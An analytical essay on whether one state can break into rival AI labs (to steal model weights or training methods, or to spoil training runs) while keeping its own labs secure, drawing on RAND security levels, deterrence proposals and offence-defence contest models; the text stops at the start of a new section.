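# Could one state penetrate rival AI labs and still defend its own?

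## Who claims that one state can break into rival AI labs and keep its own safe?

A few companies, most of them in the United States or China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many strategists expect these systems to weigh heavily in the rivalry between the two countries, so they ask what one state's spies and hackers could do to the other's AI companies, and how a government could protect its own. Large-scale hacking by states is not new. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND of how AI companies could protect their models from theft, cites press reports that American agencies ran 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. It also notes that the director of the FBI had implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers.

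A state's ability to break into rival AI labs and its ability to keep rivals out of its own are separate claims, and either could be true without the other. Anyone who makes both claims about the same pair of states has to explain how the two states differ, since the methods of breaking in and of keeping intruders out are largely available to both.

The claims also require different amounts of success. The attack claim requires one operation to work, at a price the state will pay and early enough to matter, while the defence claim requires every operation the rival mounts to fail or work too late. Both claims are hard to assess without knowing what the intruder wants from the lab.

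### What a lab has to protect

The most obvious asset to steal is the finished model. A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer produces by training the model on large quantities of data. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model. RAND cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief would pay only the running cost. The leading models of 2024 took up terabytes, so a lab has some chance of noticing someone copying the file out. But customers use these models online at all hours, so a commercial lab can't simply keep the weights offline.

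Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished know-how for training better models, are harder to protect. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues extended RAND's earlier work to cover them in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). They report that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some of these methods take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, but others fit into a few sentences that an employee could reveal at a party. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A poor state would therefore get little from a training recipe, while China could use one at once.

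The last asset is the training run itself, the long computation that produces the weights. Nobody steals a training run, but a rival could spoil one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make the point that the outcome of a run is hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong, so a lab might put a disappointing model down to bad luck. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI.)

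### Theft, sabotage and observation

Penetrating a lab means getting into it or into the companies that supply it. An intruder may want to steal, sabotage or observe. Theft requires getting a copy of something out of the lab. Sabotage requires changing or breaking something, but nothing has to leave. Observation requires the least, because a rival that wants to know how far the lab has got and what it plans next may only need to read its messages.

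Hendrycks and colleagues arrange these aims on a ladder of escalation, with espionage at the bottom. Next is covert sabotage, which they compare to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant. Their example of the ladder puts the theft of model weights on the same rung. Above that are open cyberattacks on data centres or the power stations that feed them, then missile strikes, then threats against targets unrelated to AI. The upper rungs don't involve penetration, so a lab that had shut out every hacker would still be vulnerable to missiles.

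The claim that a state can defend its own labs may therefore hold for some secrets but not others. A state might keep its model weights safe for years while a rival follows the progress of every project through careless talk.

### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

Most of this debate uses terms from RAND's 2024 study, for which researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The study sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class with the same number.

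| Attacker class | Size of one operation | Typical attackers | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
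| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public techniques, several years, up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5 |

RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. OC5 operations are the handful that the strongest states care about most, and an AI lab close to a decisive breakthrough is an obvious target for one.

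RAND's scale is least certain at the top, which is the part the two claims depend on. RAND says a system at SL3 or SL4 can "likely thwart" its attackers, or most of them, but says only that a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations". The experts also agreed much more closely about the weaker attackers than about OC4 and OC5. Many of those with a national security background told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of public cases would understate what states can do.

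The 2024 study covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, not attacks that corrupt a model or put it out of service. Reaching SL5 therefore doesn't show that a lab is protected against sabotage.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel set of five security levels for algorithmic secrets, against the same five classes of attacker. Their 20 experts worried most about risks from people, including bribery, recruitment, loose conversation and former employees. They thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and departing staff. The two highest levels would probably change a lab's daily work by requiring isolated facilities and limits on travel, and some of the protection might be impossible without government help. In their example, a lab could sensibly aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its secrets. Such a lab could claim to defend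 its weights, but not its algorithmic secrets.

### Authors who think both sides can get in

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that every state can attack rival AI projects but none can keep its own safe. Their thesis is that no great power will let a rival be the only one to reach superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If a state made a bid for dominance, competitors who feared for their survival would disable its project. They call this condition mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. It depends on AI projects being, in their view, relatively easy to spy on and sabotage. They apply this to their own country too, writing that an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would be easy to see by satellite and vulnerable to a preemptive attack.

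Hendrycks and colleagues also want both states to remain able to get into each other's AI labs. They call the attempt to harden massive data centres "extraordinarily prohibitive and unwise" and suggest formal understandings not to try, by analogy with the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against ballistic missiles. The two countries feared that a side that felt safe behind a shield might be tempted to strike first. Hardening may be less hopeless than Hendrycks and colleagues think, but it is consistent to hold that both states can get in and that neither should fortify its data centres to keep the other out.

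Hendrycks and colleagues want model weights kept from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that focuses on catastrophic risks from AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they write that a regime based on the threat of sabotage largely requires security strong enough to stop non-state actors but weak enough for countries to watch and sabotage one another. They treat it as an open question whether future AI projects will have this level of security.

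RAND's scale leaves only a narrow range of security levels for this regime. SL3 would stop well-funded terrorists and criminal gangs, but not attackers in the OC4 category, which includes many of the world's intelligence agencies. A lab at SL3 would therefore be vulnerable to pariah states as well as superpowers. SL4 should stop most of these agencies' ordinary operations while leaving a superpower's top-priority effort a chance of success. That puts the regime somewhere around SL4, and only if protection against theft and protection against sabotage rise together, which RAND's work does not guarantee. Delaney's review of the MAIM debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, makes a compatible recommendation that anyone who prefers this regime to an American race should not pursue level 5. Rivals could then see more and rely on cyberattacks, and would have less reason to use missiles.

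Delaney puts the probability that China sabotages American AI projects and the United States gives way at about 25 per cent. The figure is the product of three personal estimates: 70 per cent that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States wins the AI race, 60 per cent that it will then act, and 60 per cent that Washington will back down. Most of the doubt concerns motive and resolve. China's ability to get in is less disputed, though Delaney mentions that American work might continue under attack in buried data centres or through training spread over many sites.

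In AI 2027, a detailed scenario from April 2025, two countries attack each other's AI projects, but one gains much more than the other.

### Aschenbrenner on defence first and dominance later

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, comes closer to holding both claims, though at different times and about different targets. In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, he rejected the claim that the United States could keep its labs safe as things then stood. He wrote that American labs could barely keep out amateurs, and that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers. He expected China to steal the key methods within 12 to 24 months unless something changed. He thought it would be worse if China later stole the weights of a model that could do AI research by itself, because China could then use that model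 to improve its successors and erase the American lead.

Aschenbrenner's remedy is a government project. He cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that, even after a crash programme by private companies, China would still probably get the weights of an artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) if it made the theft its first priority. The expert thought only something like a government project could bring the probability down to single digits. This is the most specific version of the defence claim in Aschenbrenner's argument, and it rests on one person's judgement, relayed second-hand. He says that he is not among the people with security clearances and can't give a proper account of what would be needed. Even a single-digit probability would leave some risk. The first protection he asks for is air-gapped data centres, whose computers have no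 connection to outside networks, but his own list of past feats by state hackers includes infiltrating an air-gapped atomic weapons programme.

Aschenbrenner is more hopeful than RAND's experts about protecting algorithmic secrets. He argues that perhaps a few dozen people at a lab need to know the details of a given breakthrough, and that a government could vet and watch that many. He points to quantitative trading firms, which keep their edge even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. Though good evidence about rival businesses, the comparison is weak evidence about a ministry of state security with a billion dollars to spend, and Aschenbrenner offers it only for what he calls regular economic espionage. He adds that the labs benefit for now because Beijing probably isn't yet trying its hardest.

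The attack claim appears in his chapter on the contest with China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, where the attacker is whichever country leads in superintelligence. He draws on the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war, and suggests that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive. He writes of superhuman hacking that could shut down an opponent's armed forces, and of swarms of tiny drones that could find and sabotage its nuclear weapons. Hackers who could do that to an army could presumably also break into a company, but those passages discuss only militaries and nuclear forces, so the extension to rival AI labs is the reader's inference.

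His position is consistent if its steps are taken in order. In his account, the United States first secures its labs, imperfectly and with great effort. This security preserves its lead, which later gives it power over others. His argument doesn't require two evenly matched states of which only one is vulnerable to theft.

### A lead as the link between the claims

Barnett and Scher describe a strategy they call the US National Project, which relies on the same sequence. They trace it to Aschenbrenner and to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The American government would race to build advanced AI and then establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide. Among other things, it would have to stay ahead of other countries and turn an advantage in AI into a decisive advantage over everyone else. Staying ahead requires something like the defence claim. Gaining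 a decisive advantage might involve breaking into foreign labs, threats, or a bargain that others can't refuse, and they don't specify which in their summary. They argue against the strategy and rate its risks of war and of losing control of the AI as high.

A proposal in The Launch Sequence, a collection of policy essays from the Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington, covers only the defensive half of the claim. It calls for a national sprint towards SL5 to protect against attackers, including sophisticated nation-state hackers. This implies that nobody has reached SL5 yet, so its proponents treat defence at that level as a goal.

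Delaney collects several arguments, without endorsing all of them. One is that a country with a large enough lead in AI could use it to interfere with its adversaries' AI development. Another is that the United States, the leader in this case, probably won't have the security to stop China from following technical work inside American projects. Both can be true, because watching a project is easier than copying its results, and because the second argument describes the present and the first a time after the lead has opened up. They conflict if China can also steal model weights. Delaney notes that a laggard able to take unsecured weights deep into an "intelligence explosion", the phase in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, might never fall far behind, though a shortage of chips could still hold China back. On that argument, the leader's power to reach into foreign labs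 depends on having kept thieves out of its own labs before it had a large lead to help protect them.

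## When do the two claims contradict each other?

Aschenbrenner avoids a contradiction by putting the claims in sequence, with defence first. Without that sequence, both claims apply at the same time to two states that each have spies, hackers and labs to protect. Whether both claims can then be true depends on how hard attack is compared with defence, and on whether attack is equally hard for both states.

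### The offence-defence balance

In the study of war, the offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Early writers on the balance had conquest in mind, as did Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann. Their article *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998) contains one of the standard definitions, which is the amount an attacker must spend on forces to take territory, divided by the amount the defender has spent on the forces it has deployed. If overcoming a $1 million defence takes $3 million, the ratio is 3 to 1. The higher the ratio, the safer the defender. Some earlier work had counted the advantage of striking first as part of the balance, but Glaser and Kaufmann treat it separately.

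The definition needs some adjustment before it fits hacking. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that it assumes a given sum either brings victory or doesn't, whereas a cyberattack may fail, partly succeed or depend on luck. They instead use a contest success function, a formula that takes each side's investment and gives the degree of success the attacker can expect. An analyst can use it to find how much an attacker must invest, relative to the defender, for a given chance of success, or to find the chance of success for given investments. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio is the special case in which the attacker wants to be certain of success.

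Garfinkel and Dafoe also say that a balance is specific to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. It may describe one pair of states, such as England and France, or a typical pair in a larger system, such as nineteenth-century Europe. People who say hacking favours the attacker usually mean a typical pair.

### Why "offence is easier" can't support both claims

The conventional wisdom is that offence dominates in cyber conflict, according to Joseph Nye's introduction to *Roundtable 10-6* by Nye, Kollars and colleagues (2018), a set of reviews of Ben Buchanan's book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. The main argument for this view is about probability. Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University rejects the conclusion but sets out the argument fairly in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017). If attackers and defenders search the same computer system for randomly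 scattered flaws, the defender has to find and fix every flaw, while the attacker needs only one that the defender missed. Larger and more complex systems have more flaws, so they are harder to defend. However, defenders have full access to their own systems, and software makers can check for common errors before release.

If flaws are so plentiful that state A's hackers can get into state B's lab, A's lab has plenty of flaws too, and B's hackers can look for them. A's defence is then likely to fail for the same reason its attack is likely to work. If good management can close off most ways in, A can protect its lab, but B can keep A out in the same way.

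Adding more general advantages of attack or defense to the list doesn't help reconcile the two claims, because each rival is both an attacker and a defender. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists nine advantages for defenders, including that they shape and watch their own networks, that attacks take time, and that attacking risks escalation. Attackers, meanwhile, need only one success and can choose the target and the moment. But if the fact that attackers need only one success explains how A will get into B's lab, it also explains how B will get into A's.

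Better AI may shift the balance between attack and defense, but if both states have similar tools, any shift applies to both and doesn't by itself give either one an advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, notes that tools for detecting software flaws may help attackers find a way in as well as help defenders make repairs, and that the balance may shift unpredictably.

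### Slayton's argument about pairs of adversaries

Slayton argued in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (*International Security*, 2017) that cyberspace has no single offense-defense balance. She distinguishes several meanings of the term: the relative cost of attack and defence, what each side gains per unit of effort, and the advantage of moving first. She thinks a useful measure has to include what the operation is worth to each side, so she compares the benefit of attacking minus its cost with the benefit of defending minus its cost.

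Slayton argues that costs depend mainly on how skilfully each side manages complex information technology and on how complex its goals are. Copying files is a fairly simple goal. Making a machine break in a particular way is harder, because the intruder has to understand the machine as well as the computer that controls it. This is one reason she thinks Stuxnet probably cost its makers more than it cost Iran. She thinks offence appears to have the advantage mostly because attackers with simple goals face defenders who manage their systems badly.

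The balance is therefore "a dyadic, not systemic, variable", as she put it in *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), meaning that it describes a particular pair of adversaries and not cyberspace as a whole. For example, her review of Buchanan for Nye and colleagues notes that it is much easier to enter and stay in a network connected to the internet than a physically isolated one in a hostile country.

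Both claims can be true under this argument. A and B may differ in skill and goals, so A's attack on B can be easier than B's attack on A. Of the two differences, skill seems more likely to make both claims true, because Slayton finds that attack and defence draw on very similar skills. Defenders have to understand how intruders get in, and one of the best ways to protect a system is to have one's own people attack it. A state with better experts could therefore be better at both attack and defence.

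The same similarity is also a reason for caution, because a rival whose hackers are good enough to threaten A's labs probably has people who could defend its own labs. It might still fail to use them for defense, for instance if they all work for an intelligence service and the labs have to hire less skilled people.

The political scientist Brandon Valeriano objected to Slayton's article partly because it is hard to say which weapons are offensive and which are defensive. Slayton replied that her theory concerns skills, not weapons. Her reply is sound, but it makes the balance between offense and defense harder to measure, because skill can't be counted the way tanks can.

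### A simple contest model

A small model made for this question illustrates how different the two states would have to be. Its numbers are invented, so it does not estimate any real state's chances. It uses the Tullock function from economics, which in its simplest form gives each side a share of the prize equal to its share of the total effort. According to *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), this function is well suited to cybersecurity investment problems, where extra effort keeps helping but helps less and less.

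Let O be the effort a state puts into attack and D the effort it puts into defence, with a small letter to show whose effort it is. The offence-defence balance is k, which multiplies the effort of every attacker, whichever state the attacker works for. Then:

- A's chance of getting into B's lab = kOa / (kOa + Db)
- B's chance of getting into A's lab = kOb / (kOb + Da)

If an attacker and a defender put in equal effort, k = 1 gives the attacker a 50 per cent chance of success. With k = 4 the chance is 80 per cent, and with k = 1/4 it is 20 per cent. If the two states also match each other in attack and defence, the two formulas give the same answer for any k. Changing k then raises or lowers both states' chances of success equally, so it can't make one claim true without making the other false.

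To test the two claims, suppose "A can break in" means a chance of at least 80 per cent, and "A can keep B out" means that B's chance is at most 20 per cent. For A to reach 80 per cent, kOa must be at least four times Db. For B to stay at or below 20 per cent, Da must be at least four times kOb. Multiplying the two conditions gives:

kOa × Da ≥ 16 × kOb × Db

The k appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves:

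(Oa × Da) / (Ob × Db) ≥ 16

So A's attack effort multiplied by its defence effort must be at least 16 times the same product for B, whether the technology favours attack or defence.

If B puts equal effort into attack and defence, A could reach 16 with four times B's attack effort and four times its defence effort. That split only works if k is exactly 1. Other values of k break one of the claims:

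| Balance (k) | A gets into B's lab | B gets into A's lab | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (attack is easier) | 94% | 50% | The defence claim fails |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | Both claims just hold |
| 1/4 (defence is easier) | 50% | 6% | The attack claim fails |

If A knew k, it could adjust. With k = 4, it would need only B's attack effort but 16 times B's defence effort. With k = 1/4, it would need the reverse. But a state that doesn't know k, and wants both claims to hold for any value between 1/4 and 4, needs 16 times B's effort in both attack and defence, so the two ratios multiply to 256. RAND's doubts about what the strongest attackers can do suggest that states won't know k precisely.

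The figure of 16 depends on the thresholds. An 80 per cent chance for A and a 20 per cent chance for B is a generous reading of the claims, because a one-in-five chance of losing a decisive model is hardly safe. Aschenbrenner's unnamed expert had a single-digit percentage in mind. If B's chance must be 5 per cent or less and A's stays at 80, the required product rises to 76. If 60 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B are enough, it drops to 2.25.

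The required product also depends on how strongly effort affects the result. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) gives a more general form of the function, which raises each side's effort to a power before comparing the two. With a power of 2, small differences in effort count for more, and the required product falls from 16 to 4. With a power of one half, it rises to 256. In both cases, k still cancels and A still needs more total advantage than B.

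An advantage in both attack and defence raises the product more than an equal advantage in only one. If A's people are twice as effective as B's at everything, the product reaches 4 without any extra spending, because their skill raises both Oa and Da. Doubling only the hacking budget doubles the product but doesn't make A's own lab any more secure.

Effort here means effort actually made. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, warn that arguments about the balance assume defenders invest, when many firms barely do. They rate the largest technology companies higher, but note that hackers affiliated with the Chinese government breached Microsoft in 2023, which an American review blamed partly on an "inadequate" security culture. A superpower's wealth raises Da only when someone uses it to protect the lab, and money spent badly adds little.

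### Repeated attempts

The model so far gives each state one attempt. A state that wants a rival's secrets can try again, which weakens the defence claim more than the attack claim. Suppose that A succeeds in 30 per cent of its attempts on B's lab, B succeeds in only 5 per cent of its attempts on A's, and the attempts are independent. If B makes 20 attempts, its chance of failing every time is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

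| Independent attempts by each state | A gets in at least once | B gets in at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 5 | 83% | 23% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 64% |

After five attempts, the two claims roughly hold at the 80 and 20 per cent thresholds. After 20 attempts, the rival, B, has probably got in. A's chance of getting in starts at six times B's, but by then it is only about one and a half times B's.

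To keep B's total chance of success at 20 per cent over 20 attempts, A would have to cut the chance per attempt to about 1.1 per cent. Over 100 attempts, it would have to cut it to about 0.2 per cent. RAND's estimate that a top cyber power can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year makes the higher number of attempts plausible, though such a state has many other targets. The attack claim becomes easier to meet with repetition, since A needs only a 7.7 per cent chance per attempt to reach 80 per cent over 20 attempts. Repetition therefore helps whoever is attacking, much as a higher k does.

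Repeated attempts help B much less if B must divide a fixed effort among them. In the contest model, suppose a single all-out attempt by B would succeed 20 per cent of the time. If B splits the same effort into 20 small attempts, and A's defence works at full strength against each, B's overall chance rises only to 22 per cent. The erosion in the table comes from 20 attempts that are each as strong as the first. Repetition is therefore a threat mainly when the rival has the resources to keep making full-strength attempts, or when one more attempt takes very little effort, such as approaching one more employee.

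### What the model leaves out

The assumption of independence may be the weakest one in the calculation. If the 5 per cent is the chance that A's lab has any weakness that B could use, and nothing in the lab ever changes, B's total chance would stay at 5 per cent even after 20 attempts. The true chance is probably between 5 and 64 per cent. Murphy and Stone note that systems rarely stay the same, because companies add functions, suppliers change their code and new employees join, and any of these can create an opening. Attempts spread over several years should therefore be closer to independent than attempts in one month.

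Detection favours the defender. In a roundtable with Nye and colleagues, Slayton points out that an intruder who waits is more likely to be found, and that the target may change its systems, even by accident, in a way that makes the planned attack useless. In the same roundtable, Jon Lindsay of the University of Toronto argues that a failed attempt at disruption exposes the intruder's methods and so ends any spying that relied on them. The next attempt may then be less likely to succeed than the last. The model also leaves out the political consequences of being caught.

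Both states also change their effort over time. Slayton notes that Stuxnet probably strengthened Iran's resolve to enrich uranium and spurred it to develop both defensive and offensive cyber operations. An attack by A may likewise raise B's defensive and offensive effort (Db and Ob), shrinking A's advantage in both attack and defense. The Tullock function is also limited here because it leaves the chances unchanged when everyone doubles their effort, whereas Garfinkel and Dafoe find that the total amount invested can matter too.

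Nobody has good figures to put into the model. Valeriano thought that public records of breaches, together with war games, could yield usable probabilities. Slayton disagreed, because many breaches never become public and successful intruders rarely describe their earlier failures. In 2015 she asked an organiser of the Cyber Defense Exercise, run by America's National Security Agency, how many attempts a successful breach takes. He said the organisers didn't collect such data, because an intrusion consists of many activities and sorting them into separate "attempts" would distract the people carrying them out. He also thought the exercises were too artificial to be a good source.

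Slayton's argument is stronger, and it applies directly to the table of repeated attempts, where "attempt" is a simplification. The 30 and 5 per cent figures illustrate how repetition affects the two claims and are not estimates for any real lab.

### Four ways out, and four tests

Both claims can be true if the states differ, for instance because A has much more money or skill than B. They can also both be true if the tasks differ, as when A only wants to spoil B's training run while B wants to steal A's model weights, or if the claims apply at different times, as in Aschenbrenner's sequence. Finally, "success" may mean different things in the two claims. Someone might count any entry into B's lab as penetration, but call A's lab safe as long as the weights stay inside. By those standards, both claims may be just as true of B, so they would not show that A has any special power over its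 rival.

A proposed reason for believing both claims has to do more than name one of these differences. Four tests follow from the argument so far:

- It must separate the two states. A general fact about attackers and defenders changes k, and k cancels. A difference between tasks can fail this test as well: if sabotage is easier than theft, B can sabotage A's lab too, unless something stops it or it has no wish to.
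- It must support both claims. More hackers help A break in but leave A's own lab as exposed as before. A reason that supports only one claim needs another reason beside it for the other.
- It must resist copying by the rival. An advantage that B can buy, learn or steal only separates the claims until B catches up, and an argument that depends on it should say how long that will take.
- It must be large enough. An edge of 50 per cent in both attack and defence gives a product of 2.25, which at k = 1 leaves A with a 60 per cent chance of getting into B's lab and B with a 40 per cent chance of getting into A's.

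## Can a state get both by outspending its rival?

In the contest model, both claims hold when one state puts in far more effective effort than the other. The simplest argument for them is therefore that one state has more of every resource. A rich state can pay for attackers and defenders at once. It can hire more and better people, collect more zero-days (software flaws still unknown to the maker and so unfixed) and draw on teams with decades of practice. Slayton's point that attack and defence use similar skills supports this argument.

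Experience is harder to move than money, because it is held mostly by intelligence agencies. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a commission of the US Congress, Lohn (2026) describes many American AI developers as newcomers that have rarely had to deal with sophisticated spies. A stock of zero-days helps only with attack, and it weakens defence, because a flaw kept secret for use against a rival also stays open in the state's own copies of the same software. Slayton warned that a country which makes offence a national priority can end up more vulnerable itself. She thought it could stay ready to attack by concentrating on defensive work.

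### What happens when both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens to the offence-defence balance as both sides increase their investment together. They start with the example of a border wall. A wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, since an invader can go round the half-wall. Germany did roughly that to France's Maginot Line in 1940.

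Their model of hacking applies the same idea to zero-days. The attacker and the defender both search the defender's software, and the attacker gains a way in whenever it finds a flaw that the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe make three simplifying assumptions: what one side finds has no bearing on what the other finds, no new flaws appear during the search, and each side's finds grow in proportion to its effort until none are left. Suppose the software has 100 flaws, the attacker finds a share a of them, and the defender finds and fixes a share d. Then:

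expected ways in = 100 × a × (1 − d)

If the attacker and defender each find 10 per cent of 100 flaws, the attacker finds ten, of which the defender has on average fixed one, leaving nine ways in. At 50 per cent each, the attacker has 25 ways in. At 90 per cent each, it has nine again, because the defender has already fixed 81 of the 90 flaws the attacker finds. Extra spending on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, when the two sides are finding mostly different flaws, and later helps the defender, who begins to run out of flaws to fix.

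Like a change in k, this pattern gives neither of two equal states an advantage, because both have the same number of ways into each other at every level of spending.

### Unequal effort

Now suppose A spends more than B. A finds 90 per cent of B's flaws and fixes 99 per cent of its own, while B finds 50 per cent of A's flaws and fixes 50 per cent of its own. The first row of the table shows the result, and the other rows change one assumption at a time.

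| A finds / fixes | B finds / fixes | A's ways into B | B's ways into A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 99% | 50% / 50% | 45 | 0.5 |
| 90% / 90% | 50% / 50% | 45 | 5 |
| 90% / 99% | 50% / 99% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 90% / 99% | 90% / 10% | 81 | 0.9 |

Outspending B makes both claims true only if A's defence is nearly complete and B's is not. In the second row, A still fixes 90 per cent of its flaws, yet B has five ways in. In the third row, B has finished its own defence, and A's large lead in attack is almost no use. A's advantage lasts only until B catches up on defence, and each repair helps B more when A's hackers are better. Ten more repairs by B remove nine of A's ways in if A finds 90 per cent of the flaws, but only one if A finds 10 per cent.

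With an average of 0.5 ways in, B still has about a 39 per cent chance of holding at least one, if chance decides separately whether each side finds each flaw. A would have to fix about 99.6 per cent of its flaws to bring that down to 20 per cent, the threshold in the contest model. The true risk of a break-in is probably lower, since a single flaw rarely takes an intruder all the way to the model weights. Murphy and Stone point out that some notable attacks, such as Stuxnet, needed several flaws at once.

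The effort needed for near-complete defence depends on whether flaws get harder to find. In the simple version, the last flaw takes no more effort to find than the first, so A could fix 99 per cent with about twice B's defensive effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that diminishing returns leave the rise and fall intact, but the last flaws then take much more effort to find. If each unit of effort halves the number of flaws still unfound, B's 50 per cent takes one unit, A's 90 per cent takes 3.3 and A's 99 per cent takes 6.6. A therefore needs 3.3 times B's effort in attack and 6.6 times in defence. These ratios multiply to about 22, not far from the 16 in the contest model. At 99.6 per cent, the defence ratio rises to nearly 8.

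Two complications raise the cost further. Software keeps changing, so near-complete defence requires ongoing spending, and Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to come out clearly ahead only if they find flaws faster than new ones appear. Money also speeds up finding flaws more easily than fixing them. Lohn reports that software maintainers already receive more reports of flaws from AI tools than they can deal with, that some systems can't easily be shut down for repair, and that attackers can work backwards from a published fix to the flaw it repairs. In the formula, d should therefore count only the flaws that someone has repaired on the lab's own machines.

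The calculation also assumes that the two sides' searches are unrelated, which may understate the case for outspending. If both sides instead find flaws in the same order, easiest first, and A finds and fixes 60 of 100 shared flaws while B finds and fixes 50, A has 10 ways into B and B has none into A. A small lead would then let A penetrate B and still defend itself. With unrelated searches, A would have 30 ways into B and B would have 20 into A. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that highly optimised search tools might find more of the same flaws than people do. But they also cite a 2017 RAND study which suggests, though not conclusively, that attackers have seldom found the same flaws as defenders. For now, the assumption of unrelated searches is probably closer to the truth.

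The formula covers only software. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave the tricking of employees for future work, and spending may affect it differently. In their analysis of missile defence, more spending on both sides keeps favouring the attacker, because every interceptor has some chance of missing and a ship can't fill the sky with them. Bribery looks more like missiles than like software flaws, because vetting lowers the chance that an approach to an employee works, but no amount of it can find every employee's debts and grievances.

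### How large are the real gaps?

In the model, a state can penetrate its rival's labs and still defend its own only if it puts several times its rival's effort into both attack and defence. Public figures for the United States and China are poor, but they can at least be checked for a gap that large.

Spending is the hardest thing to compare. The Pentagon requested about $14.5 billion for cyber activities in fiscal year 2025, a figure that excludes much of what the intelligence agencies spend. China publishes no equivalent, and a dollar buys more of a skilled engineer's time in Chengdu than in Maryland.

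Staff numbers seem to favour China instead. The FBI director's remarks implied more than 175,000 Chinese hackers, nearly 30 times the roughly 6,000 people in the teams that carry out US Cyber Command's operations. But the comparison is unsound, because the larger number is inferred from a speech and the smaller one leaves out the National Security Agency (NSA) and private contractors. China also uses contractors heavily. The US Justice Department charged eight employees of a Chinese company called i-Soon, along with two officers of the Ministry of Public Security, over hacking between about 2016 and 2023. It described a hacker-for-hire market in which companies sold other buyers the material that didn't interest the Chinese government. In Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations*, Dakota Cary, who studies China for the security company SentinelOne,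 said the country has spent a decade rebuilding its training of hackers, including through competitions. Official headcounts on either side don't reflect this.

Indices of national cyber power suggest a modest American lead. Harvard's Belfer Center ranked the United States first and China second in its National Cyber Power Index for both 2020 and 2022, with 2020 scores of about 50 and 41. In 2021 the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research body, put the United States alone in its top tier and China in the second, but named China as the country best placed to join the top tier. These rankings combine industry, regulation and military skill, so scores of 50 and 41 don't mean that the United States puts 1.2 times as much effort into attacking or defending AI labs. Still, no index shows a gap of three to one or seven to one between the two countries. Gaps of that size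 do exist between a superpower and a small state, where the argument from resources is more likely to hold.

How much a country could spend also matters less than how much reaches the labs. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the RAND level meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders but not leading state hackers. The Reuters version in Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, adds that the story relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters couldn't verify it. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, went further and said on the record that they had not fully reached even SL3. If that is right, the richest country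 in the comparison has left two of its most important labs far short of 99 per cent.

Rosen also explained part of the reason. Stronger protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and limiting employees' access, which could slow work on better models. For a lab in a race, security takes time as well as money, and a larger government budget can't easily make up for the lost time. Wealth hasn't prevented gaps in public defence either. Lohn says that layoffs have left the American agency responsible for civilian cyber defence short of staff.

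### China's rule on reporting flaws

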